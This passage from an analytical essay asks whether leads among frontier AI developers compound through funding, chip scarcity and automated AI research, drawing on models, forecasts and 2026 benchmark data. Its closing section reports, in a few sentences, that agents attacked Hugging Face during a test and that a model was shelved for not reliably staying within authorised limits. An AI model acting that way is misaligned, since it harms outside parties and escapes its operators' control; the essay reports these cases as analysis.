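| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
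| November 2025 | $15 billion pledged by Microsoft and Nvidia | about $350 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $107 billion from the IPO and a private sale of shares | about $1.5 trillion |

The May round comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and spent surprisingly little of it, with about $131.7 billion still on hand. The money probably mattered as much for securing contracts as for paying bills, since few suppliers would reserve $100 billion of capacity for a company that might not be able to pay.

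Suppliers also have their own reasons to fund a follower. When Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips. Both companies already backed OpenAI, and a second strong developer gave them another large customer. Google's stake in Anthropic earns it money from a company whose models compete with Gemini.

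If this funding stopped, OpenAI would be affected first. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In March it raised $122 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on its going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. The remaining $87 billion would barely cover those two years. OpenAI presumably has other cash, but it would soon have to cut its computing plans or earn much more from its users.

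Anthropic could last longer. Its June cash and its own share of the November proceeds total about $237 billion. About half of its $900.9 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year, so the cash alone would cover a little over two years, and revenue would extend that considerably.

Without outside funding, each developer's computing power would depend on its own sales or a parent company's profits, which would make the commercial loop stronger than it has been so far. The loop would not necessarily favour the developer with the best model, because Google and Meta could keep funding AI with advertising revenue.

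Investors can also widen a lead by favoring the company that is ahead. In 2025 they helped Anthropic while it was behind OpenAI in revenue. By December 2026 Anthropic was ahead, and OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, after seeking $30 billion at a higher valuation in September. One investor told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO, because both companies were seeking money from largely the same people. One difficult round is limited evidence, particularly when AI shares in general were falling, but it is consistent with investors starting to favor the company with more revenue.

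### Competition among models, concentration in chips

Several companies can compete closely in models while depending on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration among both developers and suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is 10,000 times the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of companies, a figure Raman and colleagues calculated for the developers on OpenRouter.

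| Market | Index | Effective number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chips, but reports that one company, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of them. That share alone implies an index of at least 7,400.

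The figure for models is probably too low because it comes from OpenRouter, whose customers switch easily and often choose cheap models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. Even if they split that share equally, the index would be almost 4,000. This second figure is too high, because it leaves out Google, Meta and other established companies.

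Concentration among suppliers does not by itself widen a lead in models. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC, which does about 90% of the packaging, do not develop frontier models, and they benefit from having several customers. TSMC and Nvidia both bought shares in Anthropic's private sale in November.

Scarcity could still help whoever has the most money. If TSMC can package only a fixed number of chips a year, every extra chip for one developer leaves fewer for the others, and the richest developer can outbid the rest. Anthropic spreads its risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but this offers little protection if most of those chips pass through the same packaging plants.

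Google is in the strongest position to limit its rivals' computing power, since it designs chips, runs a large cloud service and develops frontier models. It could keep more of its chips for Gemini, but it would then lose revenue from Anthropic and reduce the value of its stake in the company. It therefore has a reason to keep supplying Anthropic, at least while Anthropic is worth more to it as a customer than a lead in models would be.

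## Could automated AI research make leads compound?

A company can also build on a lead without selling anything. If its AI systems do AI research, a better model does better research, which produces a still better model. The leader would enter this loop first and progress faster, but its lead would not necessarily grow, because rivals would enter the same loop a little later.

### A three-month lead when research speeds up

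Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader, and research at each company runs four times faster once its own models reach a certain capability. The table counts progress in months at the old pace, starting from zero at that threshold:

| Months since the leader crossed the threshold | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Capability gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 months |
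| 1 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 3 months |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 9 | 3 months |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 months |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 3 months |

The gap grows from 3 to 12 months of progress at the old pace while only the leader has faster research. It stops growing when the follower crosses the threshold, because both companies then move at the same speed. It would keep growing only if research speed kept rising with capability. If the speed doubled again at a second threshold, to eight times the old pace, the gap would reach 24 months by the time the follower reached that threshold.

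The follower goes through every stage exactly three months after the leader, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars, so the time lag stays at three months. This would be true even in an intelligence explosion, although the leader's advantage in capability would become enormous.

Three months might be long enough to matter. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. But the leader would have to use that advantage before the follower caught up, for example by buying up scarce chips or otherwise hindering its rival.

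For the lag itself to lengthen, the follower has to progress more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. In the next table, the leader's research again runs at four times the old pace, and any handicap begins when the follower crosses the threshold:

| Follower's research speed past the threshold | Lag at the threshold | Lag a year later | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 3 months | 3 months | 12 |
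| A fifth slower, because the leader now withholds ideas that used to help | 3 months | 5.4 months | 22 |
| Half as fast, because the follower has fewer chips | 3 months | 9 months | 36 |

A shortage of chips makes the lag grow steadily, but that alone doesn't make the lead self-reinforcing. The lead would be self-reinforcing if it brought in the extra chips or made it easier for the leader to keep its ideas secret.

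### Why everyone can speed up while the lead shrinks

So far the two companies have worked independently. Real ones learn from each other, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when they do. He starts with a single developer and defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / rate at which progress gets harder

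A slightly better model could raise research productivity, but some of that gain is lost before the next model, for instance because people have to check the AI's work or an experiment has to wait for chips. Whether improvements compound depends on the ratio of the surviving gain to how much harder each improvement makes further progress. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, while below 1 its effect fades. For example, if a one-unit improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, 60% of that gain survives, and each unit makes further progress 8% harder, the ratio is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75.

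With several companies, improvements can also spread from one to another. Burtsev shows that the field as a whole can then be self-amplifying even if no company would be on its own. Two equal companies are enough to see what this does to a lead. Say each unit of extra capability leads to 0.6 units at the same company in the next cycle and 0.5 units at the other. Burtsev's equations run continuously, but it is simpler to let the gains arrive once per cycle. Company A starts one unit ahead:

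| Development cycle | A's extra capability | B's extra capability | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.01 |

The total grows by 10% per cycle, while A's lead shrinks by 90%. When both companies have the same feedback and spread, the total is multiplied each cycle by the sum of the two numbers (0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1) and the lead by their difference (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1). So the lead grows only if a company's own feedback exceeds the spread to its rival by more than 1. With own feedback of 1.3 and a spread of 0.5, each company would accelerate even in isolation, but the lead would still shrink by 20% per cycle.

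These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that faster AI research across the industry would not by itself be evidence that leads compound. If secrecy kept anything from spreading between the companies in the first example, A's lead would shrink by only 40% per cycle, but the acceleration would stop, because neither company can sustain it alone.

Burtsev also finds that the length of a development cycle limits how fast the loop can run, because a company gets no benefit from a better model until it has trained and tested it. However much research the company does, the growth rate of its improvements can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, improvements double every ten months at best. A leader three months ahead completes only half a cycle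 before its rival reaches the same point, so a short lead leaves little time for compounding.

### Can a follower use the leader's own model?

A follower may not need to build its own automated researchers. Suppose the leader uses each model to develop the next and sells access to the fourth. A fast follower can rent the fourth model, have it write code and run experiments, and build a fifth without having paid to develop the second or third. This differs from distillation because the follower uses the leader's model to do research and does not need to train on its answers.

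Renting the model would not let the follower catch up immediately. The follower would still lack the leader's code, training data and records of failed experiments, and the leader may already be well into its fifth model. The follower would also pay the market price for each hour of automated research, while the leader pays only what the computing costs. Still, the follower would have access to the same quality of research labour, which is the advantage that was supposed to make the lead compound.

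The leader could ban customers from using its model to develop competing ones, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a request to speed up a training program looks much like any other programming job. Keeping the best model in-house would be more effective. The leader could then sell a weaker model, a narrower one, or finished products that the best model helped to make. If automated research takes a lot of computing power, the leader could also limit how much each customer can use.

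Holding back a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, would conceal more progress if research sped up. If research moved four times as fast, a company that held a model back for two months would hide progress that previously took eight months.

However, a company that holds back its best model loses revenue and customers. A thief who copied the internal model's parameters could also wipe out much of the company's advantage at once. So a fast follower has a good chance of keeping up while leaders sell the models they use for research. Automated research could make it more attractive for leaders to stop selling those models, and the follower's chance would then be much worse.

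### What the RAND simulations found

Sytsma simulated a leader and a follower over 20 years. In his model, a lead can reinforce itself in three ways. Better AI can directly speed up AI research, which is a positive λ in his gap equation. Wider use of AI can provide experience that improves the technology, which in turn leads to wider use. Higher income can pay for more hardware, which allows wider use and more learning.

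The second path can make a lead grow even if λ is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if:

learning from use × extra use from better technology > closing rate of the technology gap × closing rate of the gap in use

If both gaps would otherwise close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The lead grows if the feedback strengths are both 0.3, which makes the left-hand side 0.09, and shrinks if they are both 0.1, which makes it 0.01.

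Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it faded. The lead eventually grew in 79% of the runs and shrank in 21%. In 51% of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

These percentages depend heavily on the range for λ, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. About five-eighths of the runs therefore had a positive λ from the start, and in this model a positive λ always makes the lead grow. Combining that share with Sytsma's counts gives a rough breakdown:

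| Outcome | λ positive (about 2,500 runs) | λ negative (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead shrinks | 0 | 840 (56%) |
| Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | 560 (22%) | 570 (38%) |
| Income gap reaches 100-fold | 1,942 (78%) | 82 (5%) |

The 79% depends on the range chosen for λ, so it is not an estimate of how likely leads are to compound. If λ had ranged from −0.30 to 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have had a positive λ, and leads would have grown in roughly 58% of runs, assuming the other paths worked as before. Growth was also often slight. In the runs where the lead grew without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

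The top of the range comes from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They estimate that automating AI research could make progress in AI software three to six times faster. Sytsma uses a fourfold speed-up of progress that already doubles efficiency every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. He then assumes that half of this progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

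0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. Halving the share that stays with the leader would halve the result. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. That would be true for a few months, not 20 years, if two frontier companies were a few months apart. Once the follower automated too, both would get the speed-up, and this reason for a positive λ would disappear.

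Sytsma's model describes rival economies, so its percentages don't apply to companies. American AI companies hire from one another and use many of the same suppliers, so a leading company would probably keep less of its advantage than a leading country would. But a company, unlike a national economy, can run out of money or sell itself to a rival. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that it stays under its operators' control and that the strength of each feedback never changes.

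Two findings probably do carry over. A longer head start made little difference to whether the lead grew, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46% to 62%.

Whether a late response worked also depended on why the lead was growing. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and had the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and its access to hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases where λ was positive, but in 93% of the others. A follower therefore has much longer to react if the leader benefits mainly from sales and investment than if the leader's research is speeding itself up.

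### Experiments and computing power

Critics dispute Forethought's estimate mainly because AI research takes more than thinking and programming. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model, and only 10% for final training runs.

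If half of a project's time goes to thinking and programming and half to waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only double its speed. To quadruple it, they would also have to halve the time spent on experiments, perhaps by designing smaller tests, finding errors before a run starts or predicting which ideas will fail.

Much of the dispute is about how far better thinking can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

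*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Amodei's estimate that human researchers make a company's models about four times as efficient each year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, using automation to have ten times as many could produce ten times the yearly improvement. The essay considers this unlikely, because people may already be finding most of the practical improvements. Automated researchers might then double the yearly gain, or add only 20%. The essay also expects settling disputes inside a company over who gets the chips to be much harder to automate than programming.

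AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power one part needs to a tenth, the whole run needs 55% as much, so it is 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no computing power, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of models.

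Some improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which:

capability = the smaller of (algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute

A company with 10 units of training compute doubles its capability from 50 to 100 by raising its efficiency from 5 to 10. Raising efficiency from 10 to 20 adds no capability until the company gets more chips. If a follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up as soon as its efficiency reached 10, however much further the leader's research had gone.

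The leader could use AI to design better chips, and Amadori and colleagues note that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect these chips to help overcome such limits. But the chips must still be made and installed. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, so a three-month lead would be over long before either was finished.

Limits on computing power therefore shift the research advantage towards whoever has the most chips, which may not be the company with the best model. American developers' large advantage in chips over Chinese ones could become more valuable, because chips could run both automated researchers and their experiments. Among American companies, long-term contracts for computing power would matter more than a temporary lead in models.

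### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Anthropic has published the most direct measure. On 17 September 2026, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, it released that figure alongside other measurements of the pace of AI development. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main results:

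| Level of automation | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| AL3 or higher: AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or more | over 90% in August |
| AL4: AI does most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
| AL5: AI works fully on its own | none |

This is a very fast change in who does the work, but it does not show how much faster the research goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if people spend a lot of time checking its results.

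Anthropic worked out the shares from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. Anthropic was also about two months from its IPO, so it had a commercial reason to present its AI as highly capable.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes OpenAI's public targets as of early 2026: hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated research workforce within about two years. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers found these models useful, but OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the increase could have been from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to only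 1%.

Other evidence gathered by Cunningham and colleagues points the same way, but the size of the effect varies widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In April, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

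Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether all this is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

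They set the first quantity to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third to 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. The second must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15% to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

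The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, it has risen about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that the effect on research as a whole is smaller still. They conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

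By the same figures, a company one point ahead of a rival with the same staff and chips would have about 9% more effective research but face problems that take about 15% more effort. Its capability lead would therefore shrink slightly, even if nothing leaked to the rival.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Using those in place of the threefold rate gives:

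| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Estimate if AI made research 4 times as productive | Estimate if AI made it twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 9% | 4% |

The loop passes the threshold only if the highest estimates of algorithmic progress and productivity are both right. But the 9% gain per point is an average over 16 points, and the recent gain could be larger. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the main threshold of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

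Progress on public tests had not yet accelerated much by September 2026. The ECI record rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If automation had doubled the pace of progress for most of that second period, the record should have risen much faster. But Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026, and research takes months to reach a released model, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of the most recent automation.

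In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for forecasters with strong track records was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with the others, because a company could have such a system and still progress at about the same pace if its experiments took as long as before.

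## How much does the record tell us about a period of automated research?

Eight of the ten company turnovers on the ECI up to GPT-6 Astra happened before February 2026, when Claude still led under 1% of Anthropic's research. They are good evidence about competition between teams of human researchers. Their value as evidence about automated research depends on what else one believes about leads.

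### Three hypotheses

Leads in AI might reinforce themselves at every stage, including the years since GPT-4, or only once AI systems do most of the research. They might also never reinforce themselves, though a company could still stay ahead for years through a steady advantage such as more chips.

Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true. The table starts with invented but reasonable prior probabilities. To get each updated probability, multiply the prior by the chance of seeing as much turnover as there has been if that hypothesis is true, then divide by the sum of the products (0.435).

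| Leads reinforce themselves | Prior | Chance of the observed turnover | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every stage | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Only once research is largely automated | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.41 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.55 |

The probability that leads compound at every stage falls to about 3%. The 0.05 allows for the chance that a self-reinforcing lead is lost to an outside shock or to a rival with a steady advantage. Someone who thinks this more likely and raises the figure to 0.2 would get about 13%.

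The record leaves the odds between "only once research is largely automated" and "never" at three to four. It would leave the odds unchanged under any priors, because both hypotheses predict the same thing for a period in which people do the research. The probability of "never" rises from 0.40 to 0.55, and that of "only once research is largely automated" rises by the same proportion. So someone who expected leads to compound only after automation should be slightly more confident of that than they were in 2023.

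The ten turnovers also share causes, namely mobile staff, shared suppliers and published research, so the tenth adds much less evidence than the first.

Shifting the odds between the two surviving hypotheses requires either an argument that the period of human research resembles the automated one in the relevant ways, or observations from a time when automation was already under way.

### The case that turnover is structural

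AI research is being automated gradually. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that all the major American developers have begun automating it, and that the change is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event. If automated research makes leads compound, some of that effect should appear before AI does most of the research.

Suppose λ, the effect of a gap on its own growth, rises linearly from −1.4 a year with no automation to +1.4 with full automation. At 26%, the share of its research that Anthropic credited to Claude in August, λ would be about −0.7. Gaps would then take a year to halve instead of six months, and a steady advantage that had held the leader's gap at 3 points would now widen it to about 6. Compounding should therefore show up first as slower catch-up, well before any lead becomes self-reinforcing.

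If that slowing never appears as automation increases, we should think it less likely that leads will eventually compound. For example, if the chance of seeing no slowing is 0.4 when leads will eventually compound and 0.6 when they never will, the odds of eventual compounding fall from 3:4 to 1:2.

Diffusion has also survived secrecy before. OpenAI hid how it trained o1, and rivals matched the model within months. Automated researchers could make secrets less valuable still. With enough of them, and enough chips, the company in the earlier example could test all ten of its ideas at once and find the right one in two months instead of 11, with no hint from the leader. (A follower that is short of chips gets much less out of this.)

 

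Several companies are also automating research at the same time. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, so Anthropic was not the only company with a capable automated researcher. If similar companies automate only a few months apart, the lag between them need not grow, as in the earlier example of a three-month lead.

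### The case that it is a phase

Automated research, the supposed cause of compounding leads, was absent or weak for most of the record, so turnover during that time can't show that automated research has no effect.

Human researchers also carried many of the ideas between companies. AI researchers do not change employers, and a company can keep its best ones to itself. In the earlier example of two companies that learn from each other, each development cycle multiplied the lead by the difference between a company's own feedback (0.6) and the spread to its rival (0.5). Suppose that automation doubles the feedback and that secrecy cuts the spread to 0.1:

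| | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback of 0.6 | Lead shrinks by 90% per cycle | Lead shrinks by 50% |
| Feedback of 1.2 | Lead shrinks by 30% | Lead grows by 10% |

The lead still shrinks if only one change happens, and grows only if both do. A company could therefore automate much of its research and still lose its lead if its ideas kept leaking. This weakens the argument from gradual automation but doesn't refute it, because either change alone still slows catch-up.

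A lead might also become very large with little warning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. As AI improves, research speeds up until the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast. The whole period takes 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only about three.

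Gan's equations also show what would happen to an identical follower that started three months later. Progress is a percentage of the distance between the two milestones:

| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 9 | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| 12 | 29% | 18% | 12 |
| 15 | 49% | 29% | 20 |
| 18 | 100% | 49% | 51 |

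The lag is three months throughout, so this lead is not self-reinforcing in the strict sense. But the gap takes a year to reach 12 points and then grows by 31 in the last three months. Anyone who waited for a clearly widening gap would have little time left to respond. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes the tenfold speed-up, so the table illustrates a possibility rather than forecasting it.

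The two cases differ mainly on how much compounding should already be visible. If compounding increases smoothly with automation, 2026 should provide a first, weak test.

### Did the gaps widen in 2026?

According to Anthropic's figures, the rapid growth in automation happened between February and August 2026. The next table compares the best public models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the scores in Epoch AI's September edition. Each gap is an average over every day in the quarter. Each lag is measured on the quarter's last day using Epoch's method for Chinese models, which treats scores within 1 point as equal.

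| Quarter | Gap to second company | Gap to third company | Lag of second (days) | Lag of third (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Q2 2025 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 75 | 97 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 54 | 167 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 20 | 43 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 54 | 54 |
| Q2 2026 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 0 | 145 |
| Q3 2026 (to 1 September) | 0.8 | 7.1 | 0 | 180 |

The second company was an average of 3.0 points behind the leader through March 2026 and 2.5 points behind from April. The average gap for the third company, Google, grew from 5.0 points to 6.7.

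The record covers only two quarters after automation took off, and one of them is incomplete. The size of the lead also depends heavily on the day chosen. On the last days of the four quarters to June 2026, the leader's gap to the second company was 3.1, 2.0, 3.6 and 0.8 points.

Even a real change in λ would be hard to see this early. In the straight-line example, the gap eventually doubles from 3 points to 6, but after six months it has reached only 3.9. The gap's quarterly averages had already ranged from 2.1 to 4.5 before Claude led much of Anthropic's research. The fact that the gap between the top two has not widened is therefore very weak evidence against later compounding.

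As scaling01 points out, measuring a lag from the next model above or below the follower biases the result. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, but these hide breaks in a trend, and the start of compounding would look like such a break.

Google had no new flagship model from March to August 2026, which explains a growing lag that otherwise looks more like reinforcement. Every Google model in Epoch AI's table from those months was one of its smaller, cheaper ones. In October, Epoch scored Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and called this the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. If their score was the 169 that Epoch gave Astra in November, Google was 3 points behind, down from almost 8 in early August. A company that had fallen well behind could still recover in a few months while its rivals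 were automating research.

Then, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI scored it at 174, 5 points above Astra. Astra was 67 days old by then, so we would expect a margin of about 2.6 points if the two companies were level. The other 2.4 points imply an Anthropic advantage equal to two months of progress. The previous six company turnovers had implied an average OpenAI advantage of 0.9 points.

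Fable 5.2 was also ahead of the trend. Epoch's September trend line, extended to 9 November, gives about 168, with a 90% range that ends just below 174. Epoch said AI's contribution to research could speed up progress, but stressed that the score was a single data point.

Some of the excess is probably not extra capability. Epoch changed how it calculates scores that month. A later page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, puts the record at 173 and gives four older models scores about 1 point higher on average than in September. On the September scale, Fable 5.2 would be closer to 4 points above the trend than 6. Fewer refusals can also raise test results even if the underlying model is no better, and Anthropic claims Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

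OpenAI responded eight days later with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Fable 5.2 holds its 3-point lead only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

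Compounding may be easier to see in software scores than in general ones, because much of AI research is programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it by 3 on Epoch's software index. Two months later Anthropic led overall as well. We would expect a company whose models helped most with its own research to lead in software first and then overall. But this evidence for compounding is suggestive at most, because Anthropic had also led a prominent software test in November 2025, and OpenAI then held first place on the ECI for six months.

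Research had not become largely automated by then either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic's published timeline places recursive self-improvement in early 2027. If that is roughly right, we do not yet have the observations that could distinguish the two hypotheses.

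### When a leader stops for safety

The companies also paused or shelved some of their own work in 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic wrote that month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

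At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, a two-week pause sets progress back by about half a point. Shelving the model probably mattered more. If OpenAI had released it in mid-October with six weeks of ordinary progress over GPT-6 Astra, it would have scored about 1.6 points higher than Astra, and Fable 5.2's margin in November would have been about 3.4 points instead of 5.

A leader that slowed down for longer could lose first place. In Gan's model, a company that devotes half its computing power to research finishes in 18 months, and one that devotes a quarter finishes in 22.1 months. If the leader cut its share to a quarter, a rival that started three months later and kept its share at half would finish 21 months after the leader started, about a month ahead. Without the slowdown, the leader would have kept its three-month lead. The public record would show an ordinary turnover,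 with a follower catching up, even though the lead had not been eroding.

The same thing could happen to a lead that was compounding. Say a leader is 2 points ahead and stops for three months while its rival gains 3.5. The rival is then 1.5 points ahead, and if λ is positive, its lead starts to grow. The rival took the lead because the leader stopped, so we could tell whether leads compound only from the gap in the following months.

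A turnover after a pause should therefore count for less in the update. In the first table, turnover was twelve times as likely without reinforcement as with it (0.6 / 0.05). If a pause raises a self-reinforcing leader's chance of losing its place from 0.05 to 0.3, turnover is only twice as likely without reinforcement (0.6 / 0.3).

The pauses probably distort the 2026 record less than this example suggests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, so the effects on the gap between the two companies partly cancel out. OpenAI retook first place on the ECI in September, soon after its August pause. But a pause affects models that come out months later, so the August pause may have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra's second place in November.

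Restricted releases were a smaller problem for the public ranking by November than in April, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so the public ranking still reflected most of its general ability. However, OpenAI's phrase "first externally released model" leaves open whether an internal model had reached the self-improvement threshold earlier.

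It is less clear whether the calls to slow down had any effect. Amodei argued in September that AI capabilities should improve more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed all or part of his essay. IBTimes Australia found that product launches in early October did not look like a pause. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released major models within ten days of one another. Those launches do not rule out a slowdown in research, because the companies had presumably done much of the work before September.

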